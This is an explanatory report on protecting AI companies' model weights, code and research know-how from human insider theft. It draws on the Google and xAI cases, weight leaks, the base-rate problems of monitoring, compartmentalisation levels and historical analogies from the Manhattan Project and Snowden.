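# Protecting AI model weights and code from theft: compartments, secret-sharing and escrow

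## Insider thefts and leaks so far, and how far monitoring catches them

In security work, an insider is a person with legitimate access to protected material who takes it or passes it on. At an AI company, that material includes a trained model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it), the code and hardware designs for building and serving it, and the research know-how that staff keep in documents and in their heads. The public record of such losses is short, with one criminal conviction, one lawsuit over alleged source code theft, two leaks of weights by people the developer had given them to, and a few accidents. The conviction is by far the best documented, because prosecutors had to show a jury how the copying worked and Google's security staff had to explain in court why they missed it.

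### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics processors (GPUs) run machine-learning jobs efficiently. For that work, Google gave him access to confidential documents about its AI data centres, including the designs of its own AI chips (TPUs) and of the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded such material to a personal Google account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The charges concern specifications and designs, not model weights.

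Linwei Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal site into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. The Wire China, a news outlet that covered the trial, reported that he uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 after three monthly batches. Prosecutors alleged more than 500 files in 2024 and more than 1,000 in a second indictment in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. By the trial, the total was over 14,000 pages, and the government claimed that 2,425 of them held trade secrets.

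Ding made the material harder for Google's data-loss prevention software to recognize by copying it into the Notes app and converting the notes to a PDF. Such software inspects files leaving a company and flags the sensitive ones. Matt Linton, a member of the security team that investigated Ding, testified that the software relied on contextual information, such as the author's identifier or the folder a document came from, and that copying and pasting had removed this information.

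Google had one good chance to catch Ding. Around 2 December 2023 he uploaded another 66 files, and this time the security team noticed, because some of them held information about other employees and looked like preparation for poaching them. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding, who was in China, by video on 8 December. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his work and had no other job. In fact, he had accepted a post as chief technology officer of a Beijing startup in 2022 and had since founded his own company. Fuller closed the case after Ding signed a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed any Google material in them. Google already had logs showing a year of earlier uploads, but it found those uploads three weeks later, after someone outside the company told it about a talk Ding had given to investors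 in Beijing on 24 November.

About nineteen months passed between the first upload and that discovery. Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour after the tip, but the next morning he got onto the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it remotely.

Several controls failed here in different ways. Google restricted the most sensitive documents to staff whose duties required them, which is the idea behind compartments, but Ding was one of those staff. The filter looked for labels that a user could remove without any technical skill. Google also compared where employees badged in with where they logged in, and a mismatch was supposed to raise an alert. While Ding was in China, an intern swiped his badge in California at his request, which should have produced a mismatch, but Google did not act on it. An investigator also spoke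 to Ding and accepted his word, and this failure, the simplest of them, was probably the most damaging.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but left the theft counts in place, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026),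 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. Ding is appealing, as MLex noted in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The theft has been proved, subject to the appeal, but service to a foreign state has not. It is also unclear how much damage the theft did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone, and a defence expert found it implausible that anybody could rebuild Google's system from them. At sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In his earlier August ruling he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The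 August description is more worrying for anyone designing defences, because it means that even a feeble and disorganised thief had nineteen months to act.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had been among its first twenty or so engineers and, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), had access to components across the whole of its technology. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage of his own, after renaming and compressing them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs to hide it. On the same day he received the last of roughly $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate of the kind that xAI requires of leavers, in which they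 declare that they have searched for company documents and returned them.

xAI's routine security monitoring found the alleged copying on 11 August, The Deep Dive reported in *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*. That was seventeen days after the event and ten days after Li had left. xAI says that he then admitted the taking in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. The material in dispute is code above all: Bloomberg Law, in *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), described Li as accused of stealing the "entire code base".

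No court ruling reported so far establishes that he did. On 2 September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination and barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). Such an order requires enough evidence to justify keeping things as they are for the time being, and Li's own counsel had conceded that one would issue. The court left open whether Li could refuse parts of the order under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. That question matters because the FBI is pursuing a criminal case. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, pointed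 out that Li's answers in the civil suit could be used in the criminal case, while silence could count against him in the civil suit.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed a first version in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time and to no misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed the case for good. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's position is that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor holds xAI's secrets, Konduparty (2026) reported.

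If xAI's account of Li is right, the company lacked a control to stop an authorised engineer from sending files to his own account. Its complaint lists background checks, security training with a test at the end, encrypted disks, a security team, internal rules based on a US government framework, and compliance with SOC 2, a common auditing standard for data security. These safeguards keep strangers out and put staff on notice, but none of them would block such a transfer. The exit certificate depends entirely on the honesty of the person signing it.

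### Leaks by recipients, and accidents

Weights have leaked by a different route, through people the developer had trusted with a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a file-sharing link on the forum 4chan that anybody could use to download them. The leak is undisputed. Meta had relied on the licence to bind a large group of recipients, and this failed because each of them held a complete, usable copy on a machine that Meta did not control.

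The French developer Mistral had a similar but smaller leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a strong, unexplained model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of one of the company's older models. Again, the developer had handed over complete weights and had no technical means of stopping the recipient from passing them on.

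Some leaks are accidental. In March 2026 Anthropic published a version of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with a debugging file that let outsiders reconstruct the tool's source code. The company blamed human error in packaging the release. No model weights leaked. The missing control was a check of the package's contents before release. Monitoring staff for suspicious behavior would not have helped, because the employees involved were doing their jobs.

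### Who gets caught

These cases are a poor sample of insider theft, because thieves who draw attention to themselves are easier to catch. In a talk at a public event, Ding told investors that he could copy Google's platform, and he showed the claim on a slide. The organiser posted a write-up the next day. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show the same behaviour, though less blatantly. If Ding had kept quiet, Google might well have taken its investigation no further than the affidavit of 8 December.

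The number of known cases is a poor guide to the number of thefts. Two known thieves imply about four in total if companies catch and publicise half of them, but about twenty if they catch and publicise a tenth. Nobody outside the companies can tell which estimate is closer, and the companies may not know either. A company that finds a theft also has reasons to settle it privately, since a lawsuit would reveal the weakness to customers and bring the company's secrets before a court.

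Know-how probably does leave with employees, but it is almost entirely absent from the record. In August 2022 the chairman of the Beijing startup asked Ding whether there were confidentiality requirements on what he knew of a Google internal library. Ding replied that the documents were subject to them, "but knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. This is wrong as a general statement of law, but it matches fairly well what anyone can detect, because a researcher who changes employer carries years of results in memory and no log records it. Judge Lin observed in the OpenAI case that asking job candidates about their previous work is a routine part of hiring. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, rated human routes such as recruitment and careless talk as highly feasible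 for every grade of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

### The monitoring measures

RAND's framework sets out five levels of protection for research know-how. It adds formal insider-threat programmes at the third level and vetting to government standards at the fourth or fifth. Insider-threat programmes have fairly standard components, and the Google and xAI cases allow a rough test of each.

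Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances and outside ties before granting access, so it can't catch ties that form later. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload, and his first recorded contact with a recruiter in China came more than a year after he was hired. A check in 2019 would have found nothing. Repeated vetting is better in principle, because the employer can ask about outside employment and compare the answer with company registers and travel records. Ding's talk was public and his startup was incorporated under a traceable name. Only asking him would not have been enough, because he lied when Fuller asked.

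Data-loss prevention software can identify sensitive files by their labels, as Google's did, but copying defeated that method. It can also compare text with fingerprints of protected documents. A pasted paragraph still matches, but to check a screenshot the software must first extract the text from the image. A third option is to block all uploads to personal accounts, whatever they contain, which would have stopped Ding on the first day. This rule belongs with limits on what may leave a network, and it inconveniences employees who have an innocent reason to use a personal account at work.

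Behavioural baselines track habits instead of content. The software records how much a person normally downloads, from where and at what hours, often compares this with colleagues in the same role, and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. It should flag a sudden batch of 129 PDFs. But Ding had taken copious notes since his first day, so heavy note-taking was normal for him, and his monthly batches of uploads would also come to look normal after a while. Li's alleged copying was more abrupt, with a large share sale, a burst of transfers and a resignation within a few days. Many honest engineers also sell shares and resign when their company's shares are soaring, though.

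Marked copies are meant to identify a leaker afterwards. Each recipient gets a slightly different version of a document, so whoever finds a leaked version can look up who received it. Eleven places in a text, each with two possible wordings, give 2¹¹ = 2,048 distinct versions, enough for a staff of 2,000. A working scheme needs many more places, because a leaker may publish only an extract, and because two recipients can compare their copies, find the differences and alter them. Pasting the text into a notes app removes a mark hidden in the file's properties but not one in the wording. Paraphrasing the text removes both.

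Weights can carry marks too. The developer makes tiny changes to the numbers, or trains each copy to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. Later processing can remove these marks. Compressing a model rounds its numbers, which can wipe out marks stored in the last digits, and further training can overwrite a secret answer. Even when a mark survives, identifying the leaker does not bring the model back, as the Mistral case shows. Marks deter employees who fear identification because they have careers to protect, but have only a weak effect on someone about to leave on a one-way flight, like the one Ding had booked for 7 January 2024.

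Enforced leave, a practice from banking, requires an employee to take a block of holiday with all access switched off while a colleague does the work. This exposes frauds that need daily attention to stay hidden. It works better against embezzlement than against copying, because an insider who has copied a file doesn't need to do anything more. It would still help against an insider who had altered a system to leak data continuously, or who approved his own requests.

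Both cases suggest that companies should start offboarding departing employees sooner. In a thorough process, the company narrows the person's access as soon as it receives the resignation letter, searches several months of logs, and recovers the laptop and examines it before wiping it. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023 and kept his access. Two days later he tried to open a series of internal documents and was denied access to some of them. Google found his earlier uploads because of the outside tip, but a routine search of his logs on 26 December would have found them without it. By xAI's account, a search on 28 July would have shown the copying while Li was still an employee and still had an xAI laptop.

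### Why most alarms are false

Thieves are rare, and that makes alarms hard to read. Take a company with 2,000 staff, two of whom are thieves. Its monitoring flags 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest employees. Both figures are invented for the example, and both are flattering. The expected numbers are

- true alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false alarms: 1,998 × 0.01 ≈ 20
- share of alarms that are right: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 20) ≈ 8%

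About eleven of every twelve people flagged are innocent. This is the base-rate effect. When offenders are rare enough, even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

Even if the detector caught every thief, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 8% to 9%. Reducing false alarms matters more. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%, which means flagging fewer than two of the 1,998 honest employees.

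If the 1% false-alarm rate applies each month and falls on people at random, about 11% of honest staff, some 227 people, would be flagged at least once in a year, and about 45% in five years. In practice, the same people would be flagged repeatedly because they work odd hours, travel a lot or move large files for their jobs. That would be easier on the average employee but much harder on those few.

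Real monitoring systems count events as well as people. According to testimony at Ding's trial, Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, and another system logs about three trillion data points of employee activity. If one event in 100,000 raised a false alarm, investigators would face 60 false alarms a day. If each of the 129 files in Ding's first batch counted as one event, the batch would make up about one in every 46,500 events in a day.

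This makes the interview of 8 December more understandable. An investigator who has found that nearly all alarms have innocent explanations has good reason to accept a plausible story, which helps the rare guilty employee. Eftimiades called the work of Google's insider-threat team "horrific", which seems fair about the interview but less so about the eighteen months before it, when Ding's uploads were among millions of others.

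A second check that does not rely on the suspect's word can clear most of the innocent people flagged. Suppose investigators examine each of the 22 or so people flagged, using a method that again catches 90% of thieves and wrongly implicates 5% of innocent people. About 1.6 thieves and one honest employee would remain, so roughly 62% of the remaining suspicions would be right. However, the two checks together would catch 81% of thieves, down from 90% with the first alone. The gain also depends on the second check using new evidence. Interviews and affidavits are poor choices because a thief will lie in them. A search of each person's past uploads is better, and it is feasible because it covers 22 people instead of 2,000.

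If a security team concentrated on Chinese staff because Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals, most of the people it accused would still be innocent. Even if both thieves belonged to a group of 400, monitoring that group would yield 1.8 true alarms and 4 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the people accused would be innocent. Any thief outside the group would go unwatched. The US government's "China Initiative" led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, drew criticism from rights groups and ended in 2022. At an AI company that hires many of its researchers from China, such a policy would also lead to resignations.

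How an alarm affects staff depends largely on the response. If two people quietly check the logs and then forget about it, most of the twenty innocent employees will never know. If the employer suspends their accounts and has their managers talk to them, all twenty will learn that they were suspected of theft, and their colleagues will hear about it.

### Does it work, and whom does it drive away?

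There is little published evidence on how well such programmes work. RAND's study rests on expert judgement and a literature review, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each of their levels of protection would require. Neither measured thefts at companies with and without a programme, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the count would have to include undetected thefts, which are the ones that matter.

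At Google, monitoring raised one alarm about Ding, eighteen months late, and investigators then reached the wrong conclusion. At xAI, if its allegations are true, monitoring found the copying in seventeen days. In both cases the files were already gone. The logs were still indispensable afterwards, because Google used them to reconstruct a year of uploads once it knew whom to look at, and prosecutors built much of their case on them. This kind of monitoring seems more useful for building a case against a thief than for stopping one. Whether the prospect of prosecution deters others is a guess. Ding was sentenced to less than a year in total, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten years.

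The main objection to more monitoring is that it frightens people whom a company, or the public, ought to want, first among them whistleblowers. Monitoring software cannot distinguish somebody who collects documents to show that a model is unsafe from somebody who collects them for a rival. Even their explanations can be the same, since Ding also said that he wanted evidence. A company also has an interest in classifying an awkward employee as a leaker. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said afterwards that the document was a harmless set of notes and that the company had also held against him a memo to its board about weak security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming that it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety,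 as Berg (2026) reported in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The suit's claims are untested and concern retaliation rather than monitoring, but an employee who reads about it will still hesitate to download anything on a monitored laptop.

Defenders of monitoring reply that the law already distinguishes whistleblowing from theft. US trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic risk. But much of what worries safety researchers breaks no law, and a channel is anonymous only if employees can reach it from a device that the security team does not log. A company that takes anonymity seriously has to build that exception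 into its monitoring, and it should also let someone outside the chain of command review any alarm about a person who has raised a concern. Monitoring the movement of files but not the content of conversations removes much of the problem for whistleblowers and weakens detection only slightly, and it would still have revealed Ding's uploads.

The worry that strict security will deter good hires rests more on plausible reasoning than on data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a third-level programme to fit within a recognisable corporate structure, but they expect the fourth and fifth levels to limit researchers' travel and communication in ways that would change how an organisation works. They also think protecting know-how conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights does, because it means constantly restricting people and conversations. A researcher with several offers can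 take one without those limits.

There is also some evidence that staff will quietly undermine monitoring they regard as petty. According to The Wire China, Ding's intern testified that colleagues fairly commonly badged in for each other after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023. Once Google used badge records to check attendance, people began to falsify them, which made the records less reliable for detecting that an engineer was in Beijing.

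## Dividing staff, code and research knowledge into compartments

A compartment is a set of information that only named people and systems can access. Under the need-to-know rule, employees get access to what their own work requires, whatever their rank. Compartments restrict who can open a file in the first place, while monitoring raises an alarm after someone has copied it. Ding had a right to read the Google documents he took, so a compartment would have blocked his access only to other files.

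Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have set out what they call the first systematic roadmap for protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Compartments are central to the roadmap. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 a year, so a rival who steals a year's worth of insights needs roughly a third of the computing power for the same performance.

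A company can keep model weights on a few servers, but research insights such as training recipes usually exist in code, internal documents and developers' memories. Some of the most valuable insights can be explained in a short conversation. The company therefore has to limit how many people and machines hold a complete recipe.

### What a boundary changes

A company with 1,000 staff and ten equally valuable secrets could measure its exposure by counting person-secret pairs, where each pair is one person who can read one secret.

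| Arrangement | Person-secret pairs | People who can take all ten | Average loss to one thief picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody can read everything | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 secrets |
| Each person is in one compartment | 1,000 | 0 | 1 secret |
| The same, but 20 administrators can read everything | 1,180 | 20 | 1.18 secrets |

The 20 administrators add only 180 pairs, because each already had one secret and gains nine. But this count understates the risk they pose, because a foreign intelligence service would target one of them, and each can still expose all the company's secrets.

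Compartments reduce the risk to each secret, but not the chance that some employee steals something. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of stealing something in a year (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%, with or without compartments. With open access, the risk to any particular secret is also 63%. With compartments, only 118 people can reach it (the compartment's 100 members and 18 administrators from outside it), so the risk falls to about 11%.

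The example also assumes that each person needs only one compartment. If the average researcher needs three, the company has 3,000 pairs, not counting administrators. It also reaches 3,000 in two years if everyone starts with one compartment, gains another each year and loses none. This happens easily because people complain when they lack access but almost never when they have too much.

### RAND's study and its levels

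The RAND study, published in July 2026, drew on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Ten of the workshop's 20 experts attended in person, and the other ten took part in their own time. The participants judged which attacks each grade of attacker could carry out and how well various defences would stop them. The RAND team then turned the yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared attack with defence to find levels of protection that were too weak or needlessly strong.

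It lists 44 ways to obtain insights, 38 of them taken from RAND's 2024 study on model weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, getting a researcher to talk at a conference dinner and hiring a former employee. Know-how can leak in these ways, but nobody could steal a frontier model's weights through them.

The study relies on expert judgement. Its table of participants lists four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human espionage, but only one AI researcher. As a group, they knew a great deal about attacks but had little first-hand knowledge of how restrictions affect a research team.

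Participants agreed that compartments are the foundation and that people are the main risk, and they largely agreed on the two lowest levels of protection. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. Measures that would slow research were the most controversial. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they could not agree on whether protecting a given secret is worth the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgement to each company.

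The resulting scale has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and each builds on the one below. ISL1 should stop amateurs, ISL2 professional hackers looking for an easy target, and ISL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. ISL4 should stop routine operations by leading states, and ISL5 their top-priority ones. Compartments begin at ISL2 as an informal practice. At ISL3 they become enforced access lists, at ISL4 each compartment also has its own encryption keys, and at ISL5 compartments are in separate buildings with separate staff and suppliers.

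### Setting up compartments, step by step

A company starts by listing its secrets. For each one, it records how compact the secret is, who needs it, where it exists and whether outsiders could infer it from the finished product. The company should also estimate how easily a rival could use the secret and how long it will stay valuable. A trick that competitors will rediscover within weeks deserves little protection. Failed experiments belong on the list too, because knowing what doesn't work saves a rival months. At ISL3, the company gives every item a formal label, such as "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted".

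The company then draws boundaries, mainly where people's needs differ. It might separate new model designs from methods of preparing training data, prototypes from production systems, or general techniques from those that bear on dangerous capabilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give these as examples and don't prescribe a number of compartments. Doubling the number halves what each person can take but roughly quadruples the borders somebody has to manage, since ten compartments have 45 pairs that might need to exchange something and twenty have 190.

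An owner keeps a list of the named people who may enter each compartment, approves changes to it and regularly checks it against the access people really have. Such lists start at ISL2 in the study's overview table but at ISL3 in its detailed text. Each compartment gets a codeword that reveals nothing about its content, and members sign a confidentiality agreement that refers to it. The key that matches codewords to projects is also secret.

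A list works only if the access system enforces it. At ISL3, every repository and server checks a user's identity against the list, so removing a name ends that person's access to all of them at once. Tags on the files stop a user from saving a protected document to an unapproved folder or syncing it to outside cloud storage. At ISL4, the core of the operating system applies similar rules to copies, so an extract saved from a protected file inherits the file's tag.

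Teams will still need information from other compartments. Usually a member of the team that holds the information writes a summary that answers the other team's question but leaves out the method, and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Software checks these records for unusual patterns, especially one person or machine collecting material from several compartments.

Finally, the company tests whether the boundaries hold. ISL4 calls for independent assessors to try to get into each compartment through misconfigured systems, forgotten copies and shared databases, and to try again after the repairs. A simpler test could start much earlier. The security team puts a harmless marked file in each compartment, and every month a script tries to open each file from an ordinary account in every other compartment. If the script opens a file, there is a hole in the boundary. Ten compartments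 require 90 attempts a month.

### One question at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. One of its teams has found a training recipe that reaches a given capability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr Chen, on a different team, chooses training data. She needs to know only how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

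With no protection, a researcher who needs a training recipe asks a colleague for it on Slack. He pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who gets into any one of their accounts can read the recipe, and nobody can tell afterwards how many copies exist.

At ISL1, the company has sound general security. Dr Chen uses an encrypted company platform that keeps logs, and she reads the recipe in an internal repository. But every other employee can read it there too, so a thief can still get the recipe with one employee's stolen password.

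At ISL2, only the recipe team can open the repository. Dr Chen asks her manager for the information she needs, the manager asks the recipe team's leader, and the leader sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An attacker who got into her account would find only her own team's work and the summary. This protection depends on managers' judgment, and a friendly or hurried team leader could still forward everything.

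At ISL3, the two teams are called ALPINE and SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher prepares the summary and sends it through the logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

At ISL4, two ALPINE members must approve the transfer. A hardened machine decrypts the summary with ALPINE's key and re-encrypts it with SUMMIT's. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Dr Chen's copy. Anything she writes based on the summary inherits its export restrictions.

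At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question to an office whose staff are allowed to see who is asking for what, but not the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer in their own building, and a security officer reads it. Two people then carry it on a storage device to a handover point, where they wipe the device after the handover.

Dr Chen gets much the same answer at every level from ISL2 upwards. At the higher levels she waits longer, and it is harder for her, or for somebody using her account, to get anything more. The study claims that an attacker with full control of SUMMIT's servers at ISL4 would learn nothing about ALPINE. This holds for ALPINE's own files but not for the summary, which is now on SUMMIT's servers under SUMMIT's key. One summary may be harmless, but a good engineer could work out most of a recipe from thirty precise answers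 about how it behaves. The recipe's owner therefore has to review the whole history of requests as well as each new one.

None of the levels stops an ALPINE researcher from remembering the recipe and taking it to a new job. At ISL5, a spy inside ALPINE still gets that compartment's secrets, but a state that wants the other compartments' secrets has to recruit somebody in each of them.

### Spies inside the Manhattan Project

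The US effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War is the best-known test of compartments. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, allowed staff to know only what their jobs required and forbade them to discuss their work with anyone except designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that many workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima.

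The Soviet Union got the design of the plutonium bomb anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, passed on a detailed description in 1945. Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived there in his teens, independently gave away the principle of the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American one.

Los Alamos was also where Groves had given way on compartments. Its scientists rebelled against them, and the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia where researchers discussed problems from across the laboratory. Even without the colloquia and under the strictest compartments, Fuchs would have known the central part of the design, because he did calculations on the implosion that set the bomb off. Before moving to Los Alamos, he had worked on separating uranium in New York, and he told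 the Soviets about both projects. RAND's ISL5 would impose a cooling-off period on somebody who changes compartments in this way, which would make their knowledge slightly out of date but wouldn't remove it.

The compartments did work against people with narrower jobs. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, handed over sketches of moulds for the explosive charges. The sketches confirmed part of what Fuchs and Hall had supplied, but nobody could have built a bomb from them. The great majority of the project's more than 100,000 workers knew too little to reveal the design.

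Groves's investigators worked in a compartment of their own. Major John Lansdale, who led them, asked each regional army command to select an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the local commander, according to a counterintelligence history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The investigators did not find Fuchs during the war. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet cables in 1949, four years after the damage was done.

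George Koval's case is less famous but closer to the problem a modern company faces. Koval was an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence whom the US Army unknowingly posted to the uranium works at Oak Ridge. He measured radiation levels for staff safety, which took him through much of a site where most workers saw only one building. Every organisation divided into compartments has a few people like him, who cross all its boundaries because their job is to keep the place running.

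### Administrators as the weak point

In a computer network, those people are the system administrators. They install software, repair storage and restore backups, and in an ordinary system they can read whatever is on the machines they run. Edward Snowden had this kind of access as a contractor in Hawaii for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which kept its secrets in some of the strictest compartments in the world. NSA officials said his duties had included moving sensitive documents between internal sites. Large transfers by him therefore looked like part of his job. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of files. A committee of the US House of Representatives estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents in total, a figure Snowden disputes.

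Even Snowden could not reach everything. He told the South China Morning Post that he took his last job, at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, because it gave him access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked. He could not get those lists until the agency gave him access. An internal NSA memo also claimed that a colleague had typed a password at Snowden's computer and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

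In response, NSA director Keith Alexander announced that administrators would have to work in pairs for sensitive actions, and that the agency would automate enough of their work to cut their number by about 90%. In the example of 1,000 staff, this cut would reduce the number of people who could each cause a total loss from 20 to two. Pairing protects better against the worst case, because a thief would then need an accomplice or an inattentive partner.

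RAND's measures follow the same logic. At ISL3, administrators have no standing privileges. They request access for a specific task, and the system grants it for a limited time and logs what they do. Suppose each of the 20 administrators needs elevated access to one compartment for five hours of a 40-hour week. At any moment, an average of 2.5 of them can each read one secret. That makes 2.5 live pairs of administrator and secret, compared with 200 when all 20 could read all ten secrets. A patient administrator could still work through all ten compartments over a year of genuine repair jobs, so somebody has to review the logs over a whole year.

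The stronger limits come at ISL4. No one can open the most sensitive material alone, and the operating system stops a privileged user in one compartment from reading files in another. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an administrator who copies a disk gets only encrypted data. Security logs go onto media that nobody can overwrite, and administrators have to take holidays while a colleague covers for them. Leaving these limits to ISL4 is odd, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed ISL3 to protect against insiders, and an administrator is the most dangerous insider a company has. A company that stops at ISL3 would do well to adopt the two-person rule and the separate keys for its administrators, even if everybody else works under the lighter rules.

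The access system's administrator needs limits too, because that person can add a name to any compartment's access list. Every change should require approval from both the administrator and the compartment's owner. Executives' knowledge is harder to restrict. Groves knew about the whole Manhattan Project, and a chief scientist who chooses between research directions has to know about most of them.

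### What compartments cost research

Machine-learning research combines many fields. A change to the training data can alter which model design works best, and a method for running models at lower cost can change the best way to train them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the ISL5 rule of one compartment per person particularly hinders such work, but they do not estimate by how much.

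Delay is the easiest drawback of compartments to estimate. If a project needs ten facts from other compartments and each request takes two working days, the project waits 20 working days when each question depends on the previous answer, or two when the team can ask all ten at once. Exploratory research mostly resembles the slower case. A company could measure the delay by logging how long each request waits, but the log would miss the questions nobody asks. A researcher who has never heard of a result in another compartment won't request it, and this may well be the larger drawback.

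The physicist Richard Feynman gave one of the few accounts with numbers of how withholding the purpose of a project slows work. At Los Alamos he took over a group of technically trained army recruits who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. Oppenheimer got permission to tell them. According to Feynman's talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the group had solved three problems in nine months and then solved nine in three months, nine times the rate. He credited their enthusiasm and the improvements they began to invent. The factor of nine is surely too high an estimate of how much secrecy slows work, because the group also got a new boss and new methods at the same time, and Feynman was telling an entertaining story three decades later. But people who know the purpose of their work do find better ways of doing it.

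Feynman also described a danger at Oak Ridge, where staff were storing purified uranium. Secrecy rules had kept them from learning that water around the uranium greatly reduces the amount needed to start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the problem on a visit, and Los Alamos had to insist on explaining the physics to them. An AI company that separates its safety staff from the teams building its models would run a similar risk. Safety staff need a broad right to ask questions and look at results, which makes them another group that works across compartments and that the company has to watch.

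Compartments have also harmed the work of intelligence agencies. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that agencies had failed to combine what each knew, and it urged them to replace the need-to-know habit with a "need-to-share" culture. The agencies opened up their networks, and Snowden took his documents from one of these more open systems. No level of sharing prevents both missed connections between agencies and large leaks by insiders.

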